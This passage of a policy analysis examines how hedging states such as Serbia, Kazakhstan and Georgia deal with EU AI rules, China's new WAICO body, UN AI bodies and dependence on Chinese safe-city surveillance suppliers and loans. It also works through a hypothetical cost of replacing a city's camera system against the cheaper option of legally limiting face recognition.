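These few cases all suggest that a law works better against a purchase or function that police have not yet started to use than against one they rely on. EU legislators seem to have expected this, since they gave police systems already in service until 2030 to comply. A new law is more likely to change a system already in use if it requires police to log their searches and lets an independent body read the logs. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether a ministry is complying in practice or only on paper.

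### Hungary's 2025 law

Hungary, an EU member, is a good example for those who doubt the Union's influence. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant the Budapest Pride march. The law set fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) for attending and let police use face recognition to identify participants. The march went ahead that June with well over 100,000 people, by its organisers' estimate, and police then said they would not act against those who had attended.

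If a member state can do this, a candidate may reasonably wonder why it should do better. Part of the answer is that the AI Act forbids live identification for this purpose, because attending a banned march is not on its list of serious crimes and a fine falls short of its threshold of four years in prison. But Hungarian police could say that they take stills from video and match them later, and the Act's limits on that do not apply until December 2027, or possibly 2030 for an existing system. Until then, data protection law and the European Court of Human Rights offer better protection. The facts closely resemble those of Glukhin's case, which also involved a peaceful event, a minor offence and a face search.

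Hungary still weakens the EU's case abroad. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act, so enforcement is weakest where the national government itself breaks the rules. The Commission can take a member state to court, but that usually takes years.

### European surveillance exports

European companies also sell the kind of equipment whose use the EU restricts. In Beraja and colleagues' count of smart-city deals, Germany came second only to China. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to Shanghai's police.

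The AI Act covers products for the EU market and has no rule against exporting a system that police in the EU could not lawfully use. Export controls partly fill this gap. Since 2021 the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, has had a special rule for "cyber-surveillance items". Exporters need a licence even for products that are not on a control list if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who learn of such a risk themselves must report it.

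The definition limits the rules' reach because it covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. Phone-hacking software clearly fits. A camera on a pole is not covert, although according to the Commission's 2024 guidance, face-recognition software used to analyse stored video could qualify in some circumstances. A European-made safe-city system could therefore leave the EU without a licence.

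The double standard undermines the common advice that hedging states should buy European equipment to get European norms, though it does not make the AI Act's limits on police any less sensible. A Serbian government that replaced Huawei with a German supplier would still need the same domestic law to restrain its police. The EU could remove much of the double standard by requiring an export licence for any system meant for live identification by police.

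### Is the Brussels Effect weakening?

Mok argues that the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for data protection. It is passive because it relies on foreign companies deciding that access to the European market is worth following European rules, while the United States and China use subsidies and export controls. Many governments now also want their own AI models and data rules, so they are less inclined to adopt someone else's. Within Europe, some in industry and government, especially in France and Germany, think the AI Act places too heavy a burden on smaller companies.

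The 2026 delay seems to support Mok's argument. The EU postponed its rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A government that modelled its timetable on the original Act would now be ahead of the EU. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and bought time. If she is right, the EU has postponed its model more than it has abandoned it.

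Mok himself thinks that Europe's market is still large enough to matter, and more open to foreign companies than China's. The dispute matters less for police biometrics than it seems to, because the European market was never likely to have much influence on police in Belgrade or Astana. Legislators are also still copying EU rules. Kazakhstan adopted its AI law in the same month that the Commission proposed the delay, and Brazil's senators copied the structure of the EU's police ban, including its exceptions. Limits on police tend to get dropped when other countries copy the rules, and they were also the hardest part of the AI Act to agree on in Brussels.

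## What do hedging states do when global AI rules are negotiated?

A parliament that copies EU law can drop the parts it dislikes, but a government joining an international agreement has to negotiate the text with others or decide whether to sign what they wrote. China added another such agreement in July 2026, when it founded WAICO. Serbia, Brazil and Kazakhstan signed on the first day, although Serbia and Brazil also belong to an AI partnership that Western governments set up, and Kazakhstan had signed an AI accord in Washington three weeks earlier.

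### How China set up WAICO

The Chinese government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Beijing was inviting all countries to take part. No government had yet announced that it would join.

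Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, adds Serbia, Brazil, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and mentions 10 African and 12 Asian countries without naming them. Neither account mentions Kenya or Malaysia. Both may well be among the unnamed countries, but treating them as founders in comparisons is an assumption.

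Eight more countries signed two weeks later. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), also from the Chinese ministry, lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. On 9 November, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. It is unclear which country was the 38th.

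The signatories varied in rank. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers to Shanghai, and Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Vietnam, which political scientists often treat as a model hedger, signed through its embassy's chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stands in when there is no ambassador. A chargé's signature is as binding as a minister's but attracts less attention, which suits a government that would rather not be seen taking sides. The ambassador may also simply have been away.

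The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement first, on 6 November. Russia followed on 18 November, when its prime minister signed a decree that also told the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to the Russian state news service Vesti. No other approvals have come to light, and it is not known how many the agreement needs before it takes effect. An earlier convention, on an international mediation body, came into force only three months after China and 32 other states signed it in Hong Kong in May 2025.

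The government that signed the agreement for Serbia has since lost its majority. The Serbian parliament has to confirm most politically or financially significant treaties, so the Student List will probably decide whether Serbia becomes a full member. It can also leave the agreement unratified indefinitely, which would harm its relations with Beijing less than a public withdrawal.

### What members have agreed to

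The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public in English, Chinese or Russian, so its contents are known from official summaries. According to the Chinese ministry, the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair".

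RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, puts wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, along with the promotion of safe and ethical AI. An account from China's state broadcaster, carried by the business news site Yicai, describes the work planned after the signing:

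- Building up countries' ability to use AI comes first, through training, technical cooperation and joint research.
- WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage shared open-source software.
- It is also to support the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

The second item is relevant to the sale of safe-city systems. The organisation would introduce buyers to suppliers, its headquarters are in Shanghai, and the largest suppliers among its known members are Chinese companies. It could become a sales channel for those companies, or it could help poorer governments compare offers. Which happens will depend on who runs the matching, and that is not public.

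The same broadcaster says the agreement covers WAICO's structure, decision procedures and membership, but its report does not describe them. The organs could include an assembly in which every state has one vote, or a small council that China leads. It is also unclear whether members must pay contributions. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host the organisation's first meeting in Astana, according to the Kazakh weekly Ak Zhaiyk.

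The agreement fairly clearly imposes few, if any, binding duties. Yicai describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and reports that joining will not affect members' dealings with third parties or place "unnecessary" restrictions on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for restrictions considered necessary, but the statement seems intended to reassure governments that worried about how Washington or Brussels would react.

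Russia's way of approving the agreement also suggests that the organisation's decisions do not bind its members. Russian law requires parliament to ratify any treaty that makes an international organisation's decisions binding on Russia. The government accepted this agreement by decree, so its lawyers, who had read the text, presumably found no such power in it. This evidence is indirect.

### Human rights in the WAICO agreement

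The official summaries call the organisation "people-centered", commit it to fairness and safety, and stress the sovereign equality of its members, but none of them mentions human rights. By contrast, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI names human rights in its full title and obliges its parties to protect them.

The full text may cover human rights more fully than the summaries do. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include encouraging respect for human rights. It has also promised to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, which contains explicit human rights commitments. A member could therefore raise the subject in Shanghai without exceeding the organisation's mandate. But other members could cite the Charter's principle that the UN does not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and most governments regard their police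 as such a matter.

The WAICO agreement neither rejects human rights nor protects them. Its publicly known parts give people whom police have wrongly identified no way to complain. Many technical cooperation bodies also lack a complaints process, and this would be a problem only if governments treated WAICO as a substitute for treaties that offer a remedy.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and spoke at the Shanghai conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." His presence made it easier for hedging governments to describe their signatures as support for the UN rather than for China.

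### Who belongs to what

The main Western-founded counterpart is the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020 to support research and practical projects on responsible AI. In 2024, when it had 44 members, it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Members commit to the OECD's AI principles, which include respect for human rights and democratic values but are not legally binding.

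The table also covers other countries that keep ties on several sides, including South Korea, Singapore and India. "Not named" means neither Reuters nor the Chinese ministry identified the country as a signatory.

| State | WAICO | Global Partnership on AI (2024) | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Signed | Member | Open to it, not signed |
| Brazil | Signed | Member | Not yet open to it |
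| Kazakhstan | Signed | No | Not yet open to it |
| Georgia | Signed | No | Signed |
| Vietnam | Signed | No | Not yet open to it |
| Indonesia | Signed | No | Not yet open to it |
| Kenya | Not named | No | Not yet open to it |
| Malaysia | Not named | No | Not yet open to it |
| India | Not named | Member | Not yet open to it |
| Singapore | Not named | Member | Not yet open to it |
| South Korea | Not named | Member | Not yet open to it |

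Of the six confirmed WAICO signatories in the table, Serbia and Brazil also belong to the Global Partnership, and Georgia has signed the Framework Convention. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, and signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June. *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, 2026) describes the partnership as a common approach among partner countries to developing AI. Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the partnership for Kazakhstan and, about three weeks later, the WAICO agreement.

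Double membership is therefore common among these states, but the table overstates it because it lists countries that keep ties on several sides. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela also signed the WAICO agreement, but none of them belongs to the Global Partnership or has signed the Convention.

Governments had already shown in 2024 that they could easily support both sides. In March the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had drafted, and China was among its more than 120 sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states sponsored, including the United States. Since the two rivals sponsored each other's resolutions, smaller states' support for both is very little evidence of their loyalties.

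### Conviction, insurance or cheap talk?

A government may join an AI organisation because it believes in what the organisation stands for, or as insurance in case relations with another partner go wrong. Its signature may also be what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that has no direct consequences for the sender and doesn't commit it to anything. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want roughly the same outcome, but it is weak evidence of what a government will do once their interests diverge.

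It is hard to tell from a single signature whether a government supports the rules, wants insurance, or is making an empty gesture, but each motive would lead to different behavior afterwards. A government that supports the rules would ratify quickly and bring its own law into line. One that wants insurance would put some effort into maintaining relations with both China and the EU. One making an empty gesture would sign only non-binding texts.

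Serbia joined the Global Partnership on AI and WAICO, neither of which appears able to compel it to do anything. It did not sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, whose duties on documentation and complaints would apply to its police. As a Council of Europe member, Serbia could have signed the treaty from the day it opened in September 2024.

Serbia's record in the Global Partnership supports this reading. Serbia chaired the partnership and hosted its summit in Belgrade in December 2024, the same month that Amnesty International published its findings on the NoviSpy spyware. The partnership's commitment to human rights did not prevent the spying, so it would be inconsistent to treat WAICO's lack of such a commitment as the main danger. The new majority could test the theory fairly easily by signing the Convention.

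Georgia is a harder case. It signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, then signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, more than a year and a half after its government suspended EU accession talks until the end of 2028. The same party governed throughout. It may have sincerely pursued a European policy when it signed the Convention and dropped that policy later, but it had already passed a law on "foreign influence" over strong EU objections. Since Georgia does not appear to have ratified either text, both signatures may be gestures with little commitment behind them.

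Kazakhstan looks more like a state protecting itself by joining both sides. It sent the same senior minister to sign in Washington and in Shanghai, and offered to host WAICO's first meeting, which takes money and attention. It has also accepted some risk, because the State Department's draft letter would make countries choose between Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives. So far, its WAICO membership mostly shows that it wants to be in both. If Washington sends the letter and Kazakhstan stays in WAICO at the risk of losing its place in Pax Silica, its membership will start to reveal something about its preferences.

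A fourth motive, access to training and cheaper AI services, probably matters more to the poorer signatories than any of these. WAICO has made both its priority, and Togo and Tanzania may simply want them. Joining for that reason is a practical choice, like buying a camera network because it comes with a loan, rather than a hedge or a statement about global order.

### The UN panel and dialogue on AI

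Every state can take part at the UN, where members of WAICO and the Global Partnership negotiate the same texts. In September 2024, as part of the Pact for the Future, the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Assembly took almost another year to settle how these would work, and set out the terms in Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025.

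The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Each year they review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and write a report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. They present their reports at the dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution does not cover military AI.

In the July 2026 summary of its preliminary report, the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and describes AI's potential benefits as enormous. For a ministry with few specialists, an assessment that neither Washington nor Beijing controls could be more useful than membership of another organisation.

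The main groups said what they wanted from the resolution when it was adopted, according to a Xinhua report carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc through which developing countries usually negotiate at the UN. Its representative asked for fair access to AI and full participation by developing countries, guided by the principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the new bodies would help member states build capacity, especially developing countries.

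Some of the final text matches the Group's demands. For example, one of the panel's two chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. This is weak evidence that hedging states changed a global rule, because the public record does not appear to show who proposed what, and the EU had no obvious reason to oppose such a provision. The Group also includes countries that do not hedge, and it negotiates together with China, so a change it won may have been China's idea or one that everybody shared.

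Serbia and Kazakhstan, two of the hedging states that matter most here, do not belong to the Group of 77, which negotiates as a bloc. As an EU candidate, Serbia can align itself with EU statements, but it does not help write them. Brazil and Kenya belong to the Group and can shape its position from inside. When governments negotiate in blocs, a state's influence depends more on its standing in its own bloc than on how well it manages relations with China and the EU.

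Recorded votes are better evidence, because a state has to choose publicly. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The governments that voted in favor openly disagreed with Washington. About 70 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. Some delegations miss votes because they lack staff, but a hedging state can also stay away to avoid offending anyone.

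The talks on the UN convention against cybercrime offer a clearer example of states outside the main blocs deciding a text's wording. In August 2024, at the end of the negotiations, Iran asked to delete a clause stating that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. The request failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India voted for deletion. The EU and its allies could not have produced 102 votes on their own, so the clause survived because dozens of other governments wanted to keep it. These governments defended existing wording rather than adding anything new, but they did so on the question that matters most for surveillance, and against a WAICO founder and a future signatory.

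### The strategies of "technological swing states"

Countries with more to offer have better options than voting with a bloc. A 2026 paper on "technological swing states" studies South Korea, Singapore and India and distinguishes three strategies, which are delay and hedging, selective alignment, and normative intermediation.

Hedging states put off commitments while keeping access to both sides. India has often negotiated this way. At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, it stayed out of a declaration that launched talks on the free flow of data, arguing that such talks belonged in the World Trade Organization. It has no general AI law and relies on voluntary guidelines. India could wait because foreign companies want access to its 1.4 billion people regardless of what it signs.

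Under selective alignment, a government sides with different powers on different issues. South Korea depends on the United States for defence and cooperates with it on chips, but its AI law, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach, with special duties for "high-impact" systems. Its companies make most of the world's advanced memory chips, which gives both Washington and Beijing a reason to tolerate this split alignment.

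Normative intermediation is the most ambitious strategy. The state writes rules or tools that countries on different sides can use, and so gains influence over the standards. Singapore has done this through AI Verify, its software for testing AI systems, and worked with NIST, the American standards agency, to show how AI Verify's requirements correspond to American ones. It also led work on the guide to AI governance that South-East Asian countries adopted in 2024. The guide is voluntary, which helps explain why governments as different as Vietnam's and the Philippines' could agree on it.

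A study of 327 regional policy documents uses the phrase "pragmatic pluralism", which suits governments that take principles from several sources as needed. Brazil's Senate bill, which combines an EU-style ban with a wide exception for arrest warrants, would be an example. A large collection of documents is good for tracing which ideas governments borrow, but less useful for judging what they would insist on in a negotiation, because a government can endorse both human rights and sovereignty in a strategy paper without choosing between them.

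### Can poorer, more dependent states do the same?

The three countries in the swing-states paper are unusual customers for China and the EU. South Korea and Singapore are rich, India is very large, and all three have engineers and officials who can draft technical rules. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what Tanzania or Serbia could achieve. A fair test would also need to include a country that tried the same strategies with fewer resources and failed, since such failures rarely get written up.

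Almost any state can delay, but delay works better for some than for others. A declaration is less valuable if India stays out, while Togo's absence makes little difference. Delay may also settle the question for a dependent state, because the supplier's software keeps running while the ministry considers its rules. Serbia, for example, has put off its AI law while Belgrade's police have continued to add Huawei software.

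A state can align selectively only if it has something the other side would miss, and some dependent states do. Kazakhstan mines roughly 40 per cent of the world's uranium, and both American and Chinese buyers want its minerals, which probably does more to protect its double membership than any diplomatic skill. Serbia's main asset is its position, since the EU does not want a country surrounded by its members and candidates to drift towards Beijing or Moscow. But such assets help only on some subjects. Kazakhstan, for example, will not get a camera supplier's source code by offering uranium.

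Few poorer states can mediate alone, because that takes staff who can follow several negotiations at once and a reputation for competence with both sides. Poorer states usually host meetings instead. Serbia hosted the Global Partnership's summit, and Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting, but a host mainly controls the programme and the guest list. Kazakhstan would gain more influence if it drafted WAICO's first work plan or proposed that members publish the terms of AI contracts they sign through the organisation.

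Pooling effort is a more realistic route. Singapore and Rwanda led work on an AI "playbook" for small states, published in 2024, which collects practical advice from governments that could not each have produced such a guide. The cybercrime vote shows that a large group of states can also keep a human rights clause in a treaty when a few try to remove it. WAICO's smaller members could act together in the same way if each has a vote and they agree among themselves before meetings. If China can block proposals, they could ask for training and equipment but would have little say over the rules.

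## Does dependence prevent oversight and respect for human rights?

A domestic body, such as a data protection commissioner, auditor, court or parliamentary committee, has to check what police do with surveillance cameras, whatever agreements the government signs in Shanghai or Strasbourg. The argument that a supplier can prevent these checks rests on lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs more than staying. CSIS warned in 2019 that high replacement costs might leave Huawei's safe-city customers "locked-in", according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*.

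An overseer needs the contract, the technical documentation, logs of who searched for whom, independent testing and the power to order a halt to the surveillance system's use. If these fail, the government also needs money to replace the system. Both the supplier and the ministry that bought the system can obstruct each of these.

### Who keeps the contract secret

The best evidence on secrecy concerns loans. In *How China Lends*, Gelpern, Horn and colleagues (2021) analysed 100 contracts, worth $36.6 billion, that Chinese state-owned lenders signed with government borrowers in 24 countries between 2000 and 2020. They compared these with 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other creditors, because Cameroon was the only developing country they knew of that published all its project loans.

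China Eximbank, which financed Islamabad's safe city, uses standard contracts. Only one of its 37 contracts from before 2014 obliged the borrower to keep the terms secret, but every later one did. Overall, 43 per cent of its contracts and all of those from China Development Bank, the other big state lender, had such a clause. Confidentiality clauses were also common in Cameroon's contracts, but they mostly bound the lender. Only two contracts, both from the French development agency, imposed a similarly broad duty on the borrower.

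*How China Lends 2.0* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 371 contracts from 60 countries and found the same pattern. Among the public loans, 48 per cent of Eximbank's contracts and all of CDB's had confidentiality clauses. From 2015 to 2025, 82 per cent of Eximbank's contracts required secrecy from the borrower.

Borrowers still have some control over secrecy. Eximbank's confidentiality clause allows any disclosure that the law requires, so a parliament can override it by requiring the government to publish its loans. Mongolia is not a powerful borrower, yet it has signed Eximbank loans since 2016 without a clause binding it to secrecy. The researchers found all their contracts in public sources such as official gazettes and parliamentary websites, so countries with good disclosure rules are probably overrepresented. Most of the loans also paid for transport,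 energy and water projects, so they are only indirect evidence about police cameras.

Mauritius provides more direct evidence. In 2021 its national auditor reported that confidentiality clauses had kept the safe-city contracts from the audit office, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021). The contracts were worth $465.3 million before tax over 20 years, and the auditor could not verify payments of about 760 million rupees. Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* presents the system as the company's own proposal, and a researcher's account in L'Express traces the project to an unsolicited Huawei bid in 2015.

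But the contracts the auditor wanted were between the Mauritian police and Mauritius Telecom. *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director*, a legal column by Lex, quotes the confidentiality clause, which barred each side from disclosing the other's proprietary information without written permission. Responding to the prime minister, who had told parliament that the auditor should have consulted the attorney general, the column argued that such a clause could not override the auditor's constitutional powers. Two Mauritian bodies had agreed to the secrecy and could presumably have agreed to lift it.

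Secrecy is common with other suppliers too. Kerley (2022), in *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, notes similar opacity in Brazil, where cities buy from several vendors, and says projects with vendors from democracies share the problem. The same supplier's contracts can also be public in one country and secret in another. Privacy International reports that the French city of Valenciennes released its Huawei contract in response to a freedom-of-information request (*Huawei in Valenciennes*), while Serbia's interior ministry treats all its documents on buying Belgrade's cameras as confidential.

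### Documents, logs and tests

Technical documents help only if the buyer has someone who can understand them. In Lahore, Huawei put Wi-Fi modules inside 1,800 camera cabinets. The bid documents mentioned them only obscurely. Citi Newsroom, relaying a BBC report, says the company removed them promptly when the city's safe-city authority asked. The modules were gone before anyone had tested whether outsiders could exploit them. The authority therefore had enough power over its supplier to have the modules removed, but not the expertise to notice them in the bid documents or assess the danger.

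Logs depend less on the supplier, because police usually run the servers. A supplier can sell software that records too little, or charge for changing it, but the police decide whether an outsider may read what it records. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of OEMC Public Safety Cameras* (2023) found that the city's emergency management office had neither followed city rules on access to information systems nor made other departments follow them. This lapse shows that access can be poorly controlled without dependence on China. The public learned of it because an independent auditor could examine the system.

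Independent testing is easiest to demand before buying. Since 1 April 2026, India has required internet-connected cameras to pass a security certification before sale. The News Minute's *Explained* expected this to shut out Hikvision and Dahua unless they complied. Few countries have a market large enough to make manufacturers redesign a product, but even a small country can withhold payment until a test is done. Islamabad's police chief wanted a technical audit before taking the system over from Huawei, according to Dawn, and Pakistan still owed 5 per cent of the price at the time.

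Huawei gave Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of face recognition, which French law does not generally allow. After installation, the city invited an independent expert and a representative of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, to certify that the function was off. Privacy International objected that a visit only shows how the system is configured at the time, which is a good argument for repeated inspections. The CNIL could still act against a Huawei system, and it later warned the city that its use of the cameras was disproportionate. Among other things, they filmed private spaces and captured number plates, which the city had no right to do.

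### The power to order a stop

Loan contracts could make it expensive for a government to stop a project. Every Eximbank and CDB contract in the 2021 study contained a cross-default clause, which lets the lender demand full repayment of one loan if the borrower defaults on another. Every commercial bank loan in the comparison group also had the clause, but only 11 per cent of loans from multilateral lenders did.

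More unusually, three of seven CDB contracts treated action against Chinese companies in the borrowing country as a default, even if the action was unrelated to the loan. More than 90 per cent of the Chinese contracts also let the lender demand repayment after a significant change in law or policy. Commercial banks use such clauses too, but they are not arms of a foreign government.

In Argentina, China Development Bank (CDB) lent $2 billion for a railway under a contract that let it cancel the loan if Argentina defaulted on or cancelled a separate $4.7 billion loan from Chinese banks for two dams. When a new government tried to cancel the dams on environmental grounds, CDB threatened to cancel the railway loan, and the government quickly reversed course. A government that tried to cancel a Huawei contract could face similar pressure if its loans had such terms.

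A government can limit what police do with the cameras without cancelling the contract. Ecuador's 2010 loan from the China Development Bank, whose wording Gelpern and colleagues reproduce, exempts measures of "general effect" from its rule against disadvantaging Chinese companies. A law restricting face recognition, whoever supplied the system, would probably fit this exemption. The broader clauses on changes in law are more worrying, but the researchers did not study enforcement systematically, and no case has come to light of a Chinese lender penalising a government for restricting police surveillance.

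A supplier can also stop a system against the buyer's wishes. In Lahore, Huawei suspended its services in 2020 over unpaid bills, and half the cameras went offline, according to ProPakistani. Ali, in *A blurred image*, quotes an official who blamed the delayed payments on the fight between the police and the provincial bureaucracy for control of the project. In September 2022 Dawn reported that 2,500 of the city's 7,678 cameras were not working, including almost all of the 1,000 with face recognition.

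In December 2022, the Punjab Safe Cities Authority (2022) announced that Huawei had dropped its demands and would repair the system at its own expense within three to four months. Ten months later, more than 2,000 cameras still needed repair, according to The Express Tribune's *2,000 PSCA's cameras to be restored in November* (2023).

Lahore's authority clearly depended on Huawei, but this dependence made the system harder to run without making it harder to restrain. Police could barely use face recognition for a long time as a result, and the repairs were meant to restore it.

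### What switching would cost

A hypothetical city has 8,000 cameras, about as many as Lahore. Eight years ago it bought a complete system from one Chinese supplier with a $60 million loan. The terms matched those of Islamabad's loan, with 2 per cent interest over 20 years and no principal repayments in the first five. The city now wants to change suppliers but can keep its poles, fibre and command centre building.

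CW Pakistan's *Punjab Safe Cities Project Expands Surveillance Coverage To 18 Districts* (2025) puts the cost of two installation phases at 5.18 billion and 5.64 billion rupees, and CW Pakistan counts 17,000 cameras across the province. At 280 rupees to the dollar, that is about $2,300 per camera if the two phases paid for all of them, or $4,300 if 8,000 of them were older cameras in Lahore. The example uses $3,000 per camera. The other figures in the table are rough assumptions.

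| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 8,000 at $3,000 each, installed | $24m |
| Integration | New platform, storage and links to police databases | $15m |
| Retraining | 1,000 staff at $1,000 each | $1m |
| **Total** | | **$40m** |

The city has repaid three of its 15 annual instalments of $4 million, so it still owes $48 million. It owes this whether or not it switches systems, so the debt is not a cost of switching, but it makes switching harder to finance because the city would be paying for two systems at once.

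If the lender responds by demanding early repayment, the city would have to find $48 million immediately and would lose its cheap credit. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the remaining payments are worth about $36 million today, so repaying early would cost the city about $12 million extra. Some governments would struggle to find the cash. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 46 per cent of Chinese state lenders' public loans between 2000 and 2021 were effectively secured by collateral, often money that the borrower must keep in a bank account.

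The $40 million estimate may also be too low. In the United States, the estimated cost of replacing Huawei's equipment in telecoms networks rose from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion, according to Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022). Networks and cameras are different, but if the city's estimate rose by the same proportion, its bill would be about $125 million.

Limiting the system costs far less than switching. If the city spent $200,000 to have rules drafted, disconnect the watchlist and delete stored face templates, then $100,000 a year on an independent inspector, the total over ten years would be $1.2 million, or 3 per cent of the cost of switching. Replacing only the platform and keeping the cameras would cost $16 million, 13 times as much. A national law would spread the drafting cost over every city.

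The supplier has little power to prevent this, because the police provide the reference photographs. An update could switch a function back on, and officers could load a new watchlist, so the example includes funding for an inspector. The main drawback of the limit is that police lose a way to find suspects. That is a serious objection, but it concerns the government's policing choices rather than restrictions imposed by its supplier.

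A government that cannot raise $40 million may be unable to leave its supplier, but that dependence does not excuse refusing to spend $1.2 million on limits.

### Places that removed Chinese cameras

Delhi is attempting one of the largest replacements of Chinese cameras. In April 2026 its government began to remove 140,000 of them, starting with 50,000 from Hikvision and working in phases to avoid gaps in surveillance, according to Rediff's *Security risk* (2026). At the example's price of $3,000 per camera, replacing them all would cost $420 million, although a buyer of that size would probably pay less.

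India's new certification rules did not require Delhi to replace its Chinese-origin cameras, because they do not apply to cameras already installed, as Shiv Nadar University's *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* points out. Delhi's government cites national security as the reason. An opposition politician, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Delhi Govt To Replace 1.4 Lakh Chinese-Origin Cameras*, called the security concern a pretext for awarding new contracts to a favoured company. He noted that Hikvision cameras remained in central government projects, including metro systems.

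Changing the brand does not remove every dependence either. Singh reports in *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In 'Made In India' CCTV Cameras* that some cameras sold under Indian names contain Chinese processors, software and firmware. The example city could therefore spend $24 million on new cameras and still depend on Chinese components.

The United States has taken longer. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2 December 2026) reported that the company would stop supplying cameras there after years of tightening federal restrictions. The American and Indian campaigns both show that governments with large budgets can push out a supplier, but they are weaker evidence about what Serbia or Mauritius could do.

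Malta, a small EU state, withdrew from its Huawei surveillance project easily because the project had not progressed far. In 2018 its government announced face-recognition cameras for "problem areas" such as the nightlife district of Paceville. Privacy experts objected, and when the Huawei contract expired the government decided to dissolve the state company it had created for the project, according to MaltaToday's *Maltese government ditches controversial Huawei 'Safe City' CCTV company*.

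Huawei left Valenciennes after about four years. Privacy International says the company had decided to leave the European market, though it has continued to supply Belgrade's police. Without Huawei's technicians, the cameras would become obsolete. The contract shows that Huawei had wanted to adapt its system to French conditions so it could sell it to other towns. Privacy International compares this to an IBM programme that gave selected cities free smart-city equipment, so an American company could leave a city in the same position.

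None of these places removed cameras mainly to protect people from the police. India and the United States were worried about Chinese access to data, and replacement cameras from a trusted country can feed the same face-matching software. Even in Malta, where privacy was the main objection, the published reason for ending the project was that the contract had expired. The difficulty of leaving a supplier is therefore a poor measure of the difficulty of respecting human rights.

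### Inability and unwillingness

If dependence prevents governments from constraining their systems, there should be evidence of governments that tried, such as a supplier refusing a request for documents or a lender threatening a government that proposed a limit. Argentina's dams and Lahore's broken cameras fit this description, although neither government was trying to protect people from surveillance. There is no comparable record of a government that tried to restrict face recognition and gave up because its supplier objected.

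There is more evidence that governments did not want to oversee surveillance technology than that dependence prevented them. Serbia's interior ministry twice proposed laws to allow biometric surveillance, so Huawei was not what prevented a ban. Mauritius's police withheld documents from the national auditor. Both states had easy measures available and did not use them, which suggests that domestic demand for control, or a wish to avoid embarrassment, explains more than lock-in does.

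Weak institutions can also limit oversight. The exemption in Eximbank's secrecy clause protects the public only where a law requires disclosure and someone can enforce it. Erie and Streinz similarly argue that a state's ability to resist Chinese influence over its data depends on the strength of its legal and political systems and on how much it relies on China for money and infrastructure.

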